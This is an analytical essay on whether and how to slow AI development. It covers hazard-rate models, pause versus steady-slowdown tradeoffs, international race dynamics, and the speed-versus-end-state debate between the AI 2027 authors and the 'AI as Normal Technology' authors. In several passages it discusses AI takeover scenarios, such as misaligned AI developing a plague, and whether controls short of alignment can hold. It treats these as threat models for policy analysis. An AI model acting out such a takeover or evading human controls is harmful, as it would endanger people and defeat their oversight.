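Suppose the chance of a catastrophe never falls below 0.1% a year, whatever people invent. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then at most 37%, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is at most about 1 in 22,000. A catastrophe is certain eventually, and slower progress can only change when it happens. A delay would still benefit everyone who lives in the meantime. In slides for a talk on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

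Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to keep falling fast enough. If it is 0.1% a year this century and halves every century after that, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. Humanity then has an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely.

If the hazard depends only on the level of technology and eventually falls, faster progress is safer because people spend less time at the dangerous levels. Stopping is the worst choice because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because, as people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and their lives more, so they give up more for safety. Risk rises while technology is dangerous and people are poor, then declines. In their simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year and the chance of survival from now on is 65%. A sudden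 leap of ten years' progress in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, the safest rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk, even if speed makes each experiment more dangerous.

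"Positive" can still mean slow. Take a background risk of 0.1% a year and a dangerous range of technology with ζ = 2, where crossing in 5 years carries a risk of 0.2. If the crossing takes T years, the total risk is

0.001 × T + 1/T

This is 0.205 for a 5-year crossing, 0.11 for 10 years and 0.063 for 32 years, which is about the lowest possible. It rises back to 0.11 for 100 years. With a background risk of 1% a year, the safest crossing takes only 10 years. In both cases the safest speed is above zero and well below the original one. 2PM concludes from the argument that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but that follows only if ζ is low or the background risk is high.

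The reasoning about wealth also assumes that governments choose safety measures well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which they don't respond to technology at all, and safety improves only with the calendar. Scaled down by a factor of ten, the hazard rate in year t is

0.1 × technology / (1 + t)²

If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, with k below 1, the cumulative risk is 0.1/(1 − k). For k = 0.5 the risk is 0.2, which gives an 82% chance of survival. For k = 0.9 it is 1, and the chance drops to 37%. At k = 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. Faster progress raises the risk here because safety can't keep up, much as in the lag model.

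Real governments are somewhere between these extremes. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, doubts that wealth will help much, because fear of being conquered can lead a country to spend on dangerous technology however rich it is. This is a serious problem for applying the result to AI, where rivalry is a major factor.

The model also differs from a pause on AI because its result concerns all technologies speeding up or slowing down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back some technologies while supporting others may do more for safety than changing the overall pace. A pause on AI alone would let vaccine research continue, but without better AI.

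### What people do with the time

In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for what he calls capability restraint. He says that safety work takes time, and that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next systems safe, humanity could lose everything. In his view, opponents who admit that this could happen are in effect planning to die in the cases where only restraint would have helped.

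Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to make progress. Carlsmith mainly wants the time for alignment research, much of it done by AI systems, because human researchers are few and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent and let them solve the problem. Carlsmith expects any method of enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade, partly because the enhanced people would still think at human speed.

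The choice affects what a pause should forbid. A ban on nearly all AI work is simple, but it also stops experiments on making AI safe. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of ability and let developers continue once they meet the standard. He doesn't think of restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

Gan, an economist, adds safety knowledge to the hazard model. Research builds up knowledge, which shrinks every later hazard by the same proportion. If development afterwards follows its old path, an extra month of waiting lowers the cumulative risk by roughly

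protection learned in the month × danger still ahead − danger of standing still

His scenario comes from the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386. A month of ordinary safety research adds 0.086 of protection, while a month of waiting at the start adds about 0.002 to the risk. Waiting a month therefore lowers the cumulative risk by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. If nobody learned anything from the research, waiting would only add the 0.002.

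In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. That result depends heavily on a guess about how productive safety research is, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the danger. Gan chose a value that makes the model match the AI Futures Project's estimate that regulation would cut the chance from 75% to 40%.

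### A pause or a steady slowdown

A pause and a steady slowdown can carry different risks even if they end on the same date. Suppose AI can cross a dangerous range in two years at full speed, with a cumulative risk of 0.2 and ζ = 2, and that there is no danger while progress is stopped.

| Plan | Total time | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 2 years | 0.2 | 82% |
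| Half speed throughout | 4 years | 0.1 | 90% |
| Two-year pause, then full speed | 4 years | 0.2 | 82% |
| Three-year pause, then double speed | 4 years | 0.4 | 67% |

When the risk comes from the speed of change, the steady slowdown is the best plan, and the pause that ends in a sprint is worse than no pause. With ζ = 1, every plan has a risk of 0.2.

The sprint is an example of overhang, which is capability that people could deploy quickly because computing power or knowledge built up while they held back from using it. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so it grows 4-fold in one year and about 1,000-fold in five. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a company would resume at twice its old speed after a one-year pause and about 32 times its old speed after a five-year pause. The AI Futures Project warns that an international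 agreement could end in a very fast takeoff for this reason. The five-year figure is probably too high, since investors would have less reason to buy chips that nobody could use to train better models. But chips bought to serve customers would still accumulate.

Overhang is a problem mainly if nobody controls the restart. In Gan's scenario, after a one-year pause, a company could follow its original schedule with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and the rest could go to safety research. A rule that kept that share at 12.5% would turn the extra chips into an advantage, but companies would have to obey it just when they most wanted to catch up.

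One advantage of a pause over a steady slowdown is that people can wait at a fairly safe level of technology, while a steady slowdown also prolongs the late, dangerous part. If safety research taught nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario would still lower the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the company would afterwards pass through the dangerous levels more quickly. Fixed minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, which slow research throughout, would raise the chance by about 5 points. Requiring companies to research with old models would raise it by 17, because that rule slows them most near the end. These figures assume that the risk of each advance doesn't depend on speed. If it does, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the pause's benefit.

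Researchers also disagree about when to pause. Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, would pause late, just before full deployment. In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the start. By month 16 of 18, a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little future danger remains that new knowledge could reduce.

The difference comes from two assumptions. The first is about how useful early safety research is. Stronger systems may make the research more productive, and what people learn from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause in Gan's model moves to month 9, but the chance of catastrophe is still 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The second assumption is that all danger ends when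 the 18 months of progress are complete. If danger continues afterwards, as it does in every end-state argument, knowledge gained late protects people for much longer, and Bostrom's late pause looks better.

### How long a delay is worth

In his paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. As Carlsmith summarises the reasoning, safe superintelligence could greatly lengthen and improve their lives, and some of them die during every year of delay. The case for delay depends on how quickly waiting reduces the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, even if that chance starts at 99%. On these assumptions, a delay of a few years may be worthwhile, but a delay of a decade or more generally isn't.

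A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Suppose people want the best chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival of superintelligence, which then removes all other dangers. Another year of waiting is worth it as long as

yearly fall in AI risk > yearly background risk × chance that AI goes well

The table assumes that the AI risk is 20% today.

| Background risk per year | Best delay if AI risk halves every 2 years | Best delay if it halves every 20 years |
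|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for an individual's death | 3 years | None |
| 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure for the same | 6 years | 3 years |
| 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure for a non-AI existential catastrophe | 12 years | 57 years |

Bostrom gets 2.5% a year by assuming that people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith divides the 60 million deaths a year by the world's population, and thinks Bostrom's figure is too high. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, because it is roughly the share of people who would die each year. Over several decades, today's population would age and its death rate would climb, so Bostrom's figure becomes more accurate.

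The bottom row is for those who care mainly about whether humanity has a future. They can accept a much longer delay, since a civilisation is far less likely than a person to die in any given year. So the choice between no delay and half a century depends partly on whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future people would be a glaring moral omission. He expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for at least several years.

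### Whether rivals would slow down too

A country that slows down alone may let a less careful one develop advanced AI first. Many people conclude that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced.

Carlsmith argues that this is too pessimistic. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. When the rival is rushing, the country should rush too, because winning lowers the risk and leads to a better world if humanity survives. When the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that.

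Whether a country does better by rushing to build AI can depend on what its rival does. Suppose each country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, and a shared one at 75. Suppose also that the chance of avoiding extinction is 90% if both hold back, 50% if the first country rushes and wins, and 40% if the rival does. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to the first country and holding back is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, so it holds back. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4 × 50 = 20, while rushing as well is worth 35 if each side then has an even chance of winning, so it rushes. Both countries rushing and both holding back are therefore equilibria, and which one comes about depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Persuading each country that the other is bound to cheat can lead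 both to rush.

Mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium if the country values a shared world at less than about 56, because it then does better by rushing even if its rival is patient. Carlsmith acknowledges that restraint also fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a true prisoner's dilemma, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. A lone racer faces much less risk than in Carlsmith's example, so cheating is more tempting and an agreement needs monitoring. People who disagree about how hard cooperation is are therefore largely disagreeing about how dangerous a single project would be with no rival chasing it.

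Monitoring works only if the honest country has time to respond. In Gan's scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up. But during a joint pause both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that broke the agreement after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that broke it after two years would catch up in 5.7. A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

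With Gan's illustrative figures, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to about 32 months, and a commitment to matching safety research delays it to about 25. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan has the United States and China pause for much longer, from 2035 to 2040. Because growing computing power creates the time limit, a pause that long would probably have to limit chips as well as training.

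Even a successful joint pause may achieve little if the first country's success in building a powerful AI system doesn't end the danger for the other. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if that success ends the danger for both, for example because the first country can then stop unsafe projects elsewhere. If the other country still has to go through the same dangerous period, the chance is 79%.

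### Power, lost ground and pauses without an end

Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Within one country this needn't happen, because an AI regulator could certify systems without building any, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. No such neutral body exists between great powers. Inspectors judging whether an American system was safe would have to see how it worked, and the US government would expect some of them to pass that on to China. The obvious alternatives are to merge the countries' AI projects or to let one dominant country enforce the rules, and both bring the world closer to the conditions for lock-in.

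Stopping research on better methods is harder still. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader after about 27 months, and one with 1% after about 53. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need a frightening amount of surveillance to be sure that nobody anywhere was working on algorithms. Carlsmith therefore thinks a pause of a few years may be feasible but doubts that a pause of several decades is.

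A pause meant to prevent an AI takeover could make a human dictatorship more likely, though an unrestrained race can also concentrate power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and setting dates on which their powers expire.

Restraint can also make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian countries. A freeze that kept everyone in place would prevent this in principle, but a leader that had to share its methods for inspection would still lose ground. If the rival then rose quickly, the leader might have a motive for preventive war under Powell's condition. Some domestic rules could make the country that adopts them safer but the world less safe. Gan finds this for the monthly risk limit and the rule on older research models. Both slow the leader late in the process, when a rival with very capable systems can catch up.

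A pause that never ends has a different drawback, because other existential risks add up during the wait. If they total 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk. Once the danger from AI is down to 1%, waiting more than ten further years adds more risk than it removes in the simplified model, even if it eliminates the danger from AI completely. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would demand a formal proof of safety before lifting a pause. This is a good reason to agree in advance on the conditions for restarting, but a weak objection to pausing while the risk is high and falling.

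### When delay changes the end state

More time is much of what people need to deal with speed-dependent risks. Given time, maintainers get through their list of software flaws, workers retire or find new jobs while a temporary automation tax supports them, and courts catch up with their cases. Most of these people would do so without further intervention.

Slowing AI down affects end-state risks differently. Suppose competition between states will become ruinous once AI reaches a certain level, unless governments first conclude a treaty that binds every serious competitor. Suppose they have a 5% chance of concluding it each year. The chance that the treaty exists in time is about 23% if AI reaches that level in 5 years and about 92% if it takes 50.

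Delay is very valuable here because it gives governments more years to keep trying, and it would achieve nothing if they didn't try. If they respond to having ten times as long by working a tenth as hard, and their yearly chance of success falls to 0.5%, the treaty still has only a 22% chance of existing after 50 years. If they instead raise their yearly chance to 25%, the treaty has a 76% chance of existing by the end of the original 5 years, without any slowdown.

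The treaty also has to outlast the slowdown. Likewise, an alignment method must still work on much more capable systems, and a division of military command must be one that no president can undo. Using the extra time to test current models more would help less, unless the results applied to later ones.

A permanent slowdown or ban could also prevent a bad end state, but only while it held. If a ban has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. A permanent ban is itself an end state, and people should compare it with the other possible end states. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no ban would hold well enough to make that possible anyway.

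With mixed risks, such as a seizure of power, a slowdown is worth most before the bad state begins.

### The politics of slowing down in late 2026

The August and September plans were still proposals when Gan analysed them in November. The delays they propose are short. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, so a domestic rule can safely aim for a delay of about a year at most. The project's plan for the United States and China would go much further. Inspectors would count chips, and training would be allowed only in data centres they had audited.

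Companies could slow down sooner if they agreed among themselves, but competition law makes that risky. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

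The lawsuit creates a problem for anyone who sees the race as a stag hunt. Each company needs to hear that the others are willing to hold back, but the plaintiffs treat such statements as evidence of a conspiracy. A government rule would avoid this, because companies obeying a law wouldn't need an agreement with each other. That favours domestic regulation, which Carlsmith already considers the most promising kind of collective restraint.

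*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The deadline applies to governments and does not limit the pace of AI. A framework could change the end state if it created a body with lasting powers of inspection and both the United States and China accepted it. A year is very little time to negotiate that, and a slowdown in AI would help most if it gave negotiators longer without making the matter seem less urgent.

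## Disputes that confuse speed with end state

In public debates about AI, people often answer a claim about where the changes will end with a claim about how fast they will come. For example, someone worries that machines will eventually run everything, and a critic replies that this would take decades. Both can be right, so the reply doesn't answer the worry.

### Descendants with strange values

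In a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argued that people who fear AI with alien values mostly fear the future in general. He makes three assumptions:

- Human cultures can differ enormously.
- Over the past 100,000 years they have changed at rates that roughly followed technological and economic change.
- Technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so.

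Hanson concludes that human descendants will soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI. He writes that "our default future was never going to be aligned". At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. People alive today might then have to live among much more powerful descendants who reject today's values.

Hanson tries to turn an end-state argument into one about speed. The usual fear is that beings with the wrong values will end up in charge. If that was going to happen anyway, AI mainly makes it happen sooner. Hanson lists only three main differences between his scenario, where this happens anyway, and a sudden AI takeover. In the takeover, the descendants would consist of metal and mathematics, change would come much faster (implausibly fast, he thinks), and a single AI would be less likely than a whole world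 to respect the property of obsolete humans.

The attempt only half succeeds. If change were ten times slower, values would shift much less within one lifetime, so the old would have less to fear from the young. But values would eventually drift just as far. If Hanson's assumptions are right, the worry about the end state applies to human descendants as well as to AI. We would then have reason to worry about both or about neither, and his argument doesn't settle which.

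Carlsmith thinks that people who accept Hanson's premises should worry about both. If values would otherwise drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control it more. Hanson's supporters can answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith replies that almost any beings would be glad of the process that produced them, even beings who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible. He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad, after reflection. If good arguments could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily defend change this way, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling the values of future people.

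They also disagree about whether AI values would differ in kind from human ones. Hanson expects AI systems to think roughly as people do, because developers will design them for roles that people now fill. Carlsmith thinks this inference is hasty, since a system can fit into the human economy without having values like ours. He also suspects that the Greeks, on reflection, would be less horrified by our values than Hanson claims. If so, there may be a difference in kind, because human descendants might still respond to arguments that would move us, and nobody has shown that AI systems would.

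Cultural drift also normally leaves people alive, even when grandparents dislike their grandchildren's values. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that his list of differences doesn't highlight the death of all humans. Carlsmith likewise separates the problem of making the future good from that of making sure AI doesn't kill everyone, and sees Hanson's point about drift as relevant only to the first problem.

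In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson writes that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property, but the threat of punishment mainly stops them, along with the fear that the next such coalition might target them. He expects the same threats to restrain AI systems. But workers also expect to become retirees themselves, which gives them a reason for restraint that AI systems would lack, since they would not expect to become human. Carlsmith points out that laws protecting people may stop working once AI systems have most of the hard power.

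A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives Hanson some support, arguing that clever people don't band together against everyone else, although they might win, because they have little in common besides being clever. AI systems might not unite either, and might need the law to deal with each other. Whether that would protect humans is a question about the end state, and the pace of cultural change has no bearing on it.

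### Slow technology and safe technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform society about as slowly as electricity did. They divide the process into inventing methods, turning them into products, individual adoption and wider diffusion through society, and find a speed limit at each stage. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

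The AI Futures Project published a reply the same year. Its writers were by then known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. They dispute six theses, only two of which are about speed.

| Thesis disputed | Reply | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | The boldest users set the pace, and the most careful ones don't | Speed |
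| Strict limits hold back AI progress | The limits depend on how much data AI needs in order to learn, and that could fall | Speed |
| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | There is no reason to expect ability to stop at the human level | End state |
| People can control AI without aligning it | This works only while AI is close to human level | End state |
| Policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority | Covid-19 looked speculative in early 2020 | Strength of evidence |
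| Nobody needs to prepare for distant risks yet | People usually regret not having started earlier | Date |

The two sides disagree even on how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide to their views published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

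Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, and AI takes fifty years to spread. Regulators would have time to adjust, many displaced workers would reach retirement, and a country with a short lead in AI would gain less from it. But their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists many dangers that would remain, including inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance and authoritarian government. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, these matter far more than the catastrophic risks, because the dangers on their list come from people using AI to advance their own interests.

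Gradual disempowerment would also remain, because it happens through slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the mechanism when they write that requiring human approval of every decision usually turns the human into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe alternative. They expect people to stay in control through audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns instead, partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That reason is sound while AI makes those errors, but it weakens as AI becomes more reliable, even if that happens slowly.

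Narayanan and Kapoor respond to concerns about competition by arguing that earlier races to cut corners on safety have ended. American meatpackers and steamboat owners neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. Such regulation works when one government has authority over all the competitors. No government has that authority over rival armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. The AI Futures Project replies that the military is central to any arms race.

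Slow diffusion removes the premise that warnings of an AI takeover come too late, but the other premises of the takeover argument need a separate answer. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in their AI as Normal Technology guide. They say their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely different, and that a reader can accept one without the other. Their argument about safety is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this isn't particularly hard. The history of electric motors supports their argument about the economy, so anyone who finds it reassuring about a takeover is relying on the wrong argument.

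The AI Futures Project also mixes the two kinds of claim. It says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over its forecast that, within two to ten years, AI will start improving itself until it is too capable for the limits they describe. The timing affects how urgent the problem is, but the controls would also fail if AI became that capable after a century. The project gives a better reply near the end of its essay, where it says that a slow timetable only makes superintelligence "a problem for our children".

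### What each side has revised

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which members of both camps wrote together, gives three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Those medians are 2030, 2033 and 2035, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out in April 2025.

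In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean a system that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world.

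Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded the most on self-improvement. In 2025 they mentioned in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. By July 2026 this exception was part of the thesis. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say they take self-improvement seriously and will test for it regularly. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They still expect the pace of change to be limited more by people and organisations than by AI's abilities.

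In their joint statement in Asterisk, the two camps agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that AI as capable as the best humans would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. They also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but the cryptographic results of late 2026 already contradict this.

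All these revisions are about speed and dates. On the end state, Narayanan and Kapoor say in the joint statement that a gradual route to such AI leads to a point too distant for anyone to foresee or plan for. *AI 2027* argues that controls other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Faster or slower progress next year would not show which view of the end state is right.

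### Whether takeoff speed explains the disagreement

Ajeya Cotra offers a general explanation of such disputes in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Ten years ago people argued about when human-level AI would arrive. Now even many sceptics expect it soon, and Cotra suspects that people disagree mainly about what happens next. For example, if AI in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in each calendar year?

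On a fast-takeoff view, the answer soon becomes hundreds or more. On what specialists call a slow-takeoff view, AI has to automate factories and chip-making first, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect hardly any acceleration.

Different assumptions about the speed of progress explain much of the disagreement about leads in AI. At 400 years of progress per calendar year, a six-month lead amounts to two centuries of weapons technology. People who assume different rates will disagree about whether one country or company could seize power, whether a rival would start a war to prevent it, and whether courts and regulators can keep up.

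Cotra's other main example fits less well. She writes that misaligned AI could cause extinction if it could easily develop a plague and machines that let it survive without people. This danger depends on what AI can eventually build. If developing them took fifty years, humans would then face the same danger, unless they had used the time to solve alignment or build defences. Her single measure combines how fast technology advances with how far it gets, and people can disagree about either one alone.

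Takeoff speed probably isn't most of the disagreement about AI risk, because people can agree about speed and still disagree about the risk. Hanson and Kulveit and colleagues both consider gradual change, yet Hanson expects lawful capitalism to carry on, while Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about takeoff speed, but both take the danger of a takeover very seriously. A passage in their exchange opens with the statement that their main disagreement isn't about what happens after superintelligence arrives.

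Agreeing on takeoff speed also doesn't settle disputes about values. Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the outcome is a catastrophe, because one would be content to be governed by a benevolent AI and the other thinks humans should govern themselves.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) proposes a rival explanation, that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and do it better. This explanation is about the end state, and it fits disputes over jobs better than Cotra's does. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. But theahura's explanation can't cover the whole debate either, because economists who assume that machines can do all the essential work still disagree about what would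 happen to wages.

### Recurring errors

Three mistakes come up again and again in these disputes, and careful writers make them too.

**Inferring safety from slowness.** In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that because they reject fast takeoff, they see no need to imagine a world beyond the one they describe. They expect to be better able to anticipate the next stage once that world arrives. Yet they also accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Waiting is reasonable if people will still be able to change course later, but slowness alone doesn't guarantee that. Similarly, the path that *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* calls safest could be safer than the alternatives and still end badly.

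**Delay can postpone a problem without solving it.** Cotra would welcome a slowdown that gave people "a year or two to absorb the impacts" of technology from 2100 before they had to deal with technology from 2200. This makes sense for impacts that people can absorb, such as a wave of new medicines, but not for a weapon with no defence or an economy that no longer needs workers, because two years of getting used to either would change very little. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down provides valuable time, but they criticise opponents of the AI industry who treat it as the main way to keep society safe. They want more attention to what institutions do with that time.

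**An outcome isn't inevitable just because it is an equilibrium.** If AI can do everything better than people, theahura writes, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left for them. An economy without human workers might well be an equilibrium, since no employer would gain by hiring a person, but it might not be the only one. Voters could reserve some jobs for people while they still had the power to do so, and customers could keep paying for human work. The stag hunt between two countries has two equilibria, so showing that one exists doesn't show that it will come about. Someone who predicts an equilibrium has to explain what moves the world towards it and why nothing stops that movement.

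### Objections to the distinction

One weakness of the distinction between speed and end state is that every end state is temporary over a long enough period. Feudalism probably seemed permanent to most people who lived under it. The end-state test is about what would happen once the change is over, which will never be the case if values and institutions keep changing forever, as Hanson expects.

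An end state doesn't have to last forever to matter, though. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling each year would last about a hundred years on average, which is longer than most of its subjects would live. Extinction is permanent. The objection does show that anyone making an end-state argument should specify how long the bad state would last and what might end it. It can also count against slowing down, because if faster social change made the dictatorship ten times as likely to fall each year, it would last only about ten years on average.

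A different objection is that speed and end state can't be separated, because a fast enough transition decides the end state. Rapid progress could put one company in charge of the world, whereas slower progress might leave power permanently divided. Both camps in the normal-technology dispute warn that rapid, secret improvement in AI could be catastrophic, because secrecy would prevent the oversight and coordination that people might need.

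The category of mixed arguments covers cases where the speed of change affects the end state. If nearly every argument turned out to be mixed, the category would be of little use, and sorting single premises would be more useful than sorting whole arguments. Anyone making a mixed argument still has to show that slower change would lead to a different end state. If the world can settle into only one end state, as some arguments from competition imply, changing the speed won't change where it ends up.

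The slowdown test assumes the same changes at a tenth of the pace, and perhaps the hardest objection to it is that this may be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own effects. On their view, people shape AI while they adopt it, by writing rules, refusing some uses and redesigning others. A society that took fifty years over these choices would therefore build different systems from one that took five.

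The test can still show whether an argument, as stated, depends on pace. But predicting what a real slowdown would do requires knowing who would make the extra choices and what they would want. Cars were adopted slowly, yet for decades their makers didn't consider safety their responsibility. Changing that took public pressure and regulation as well as time.
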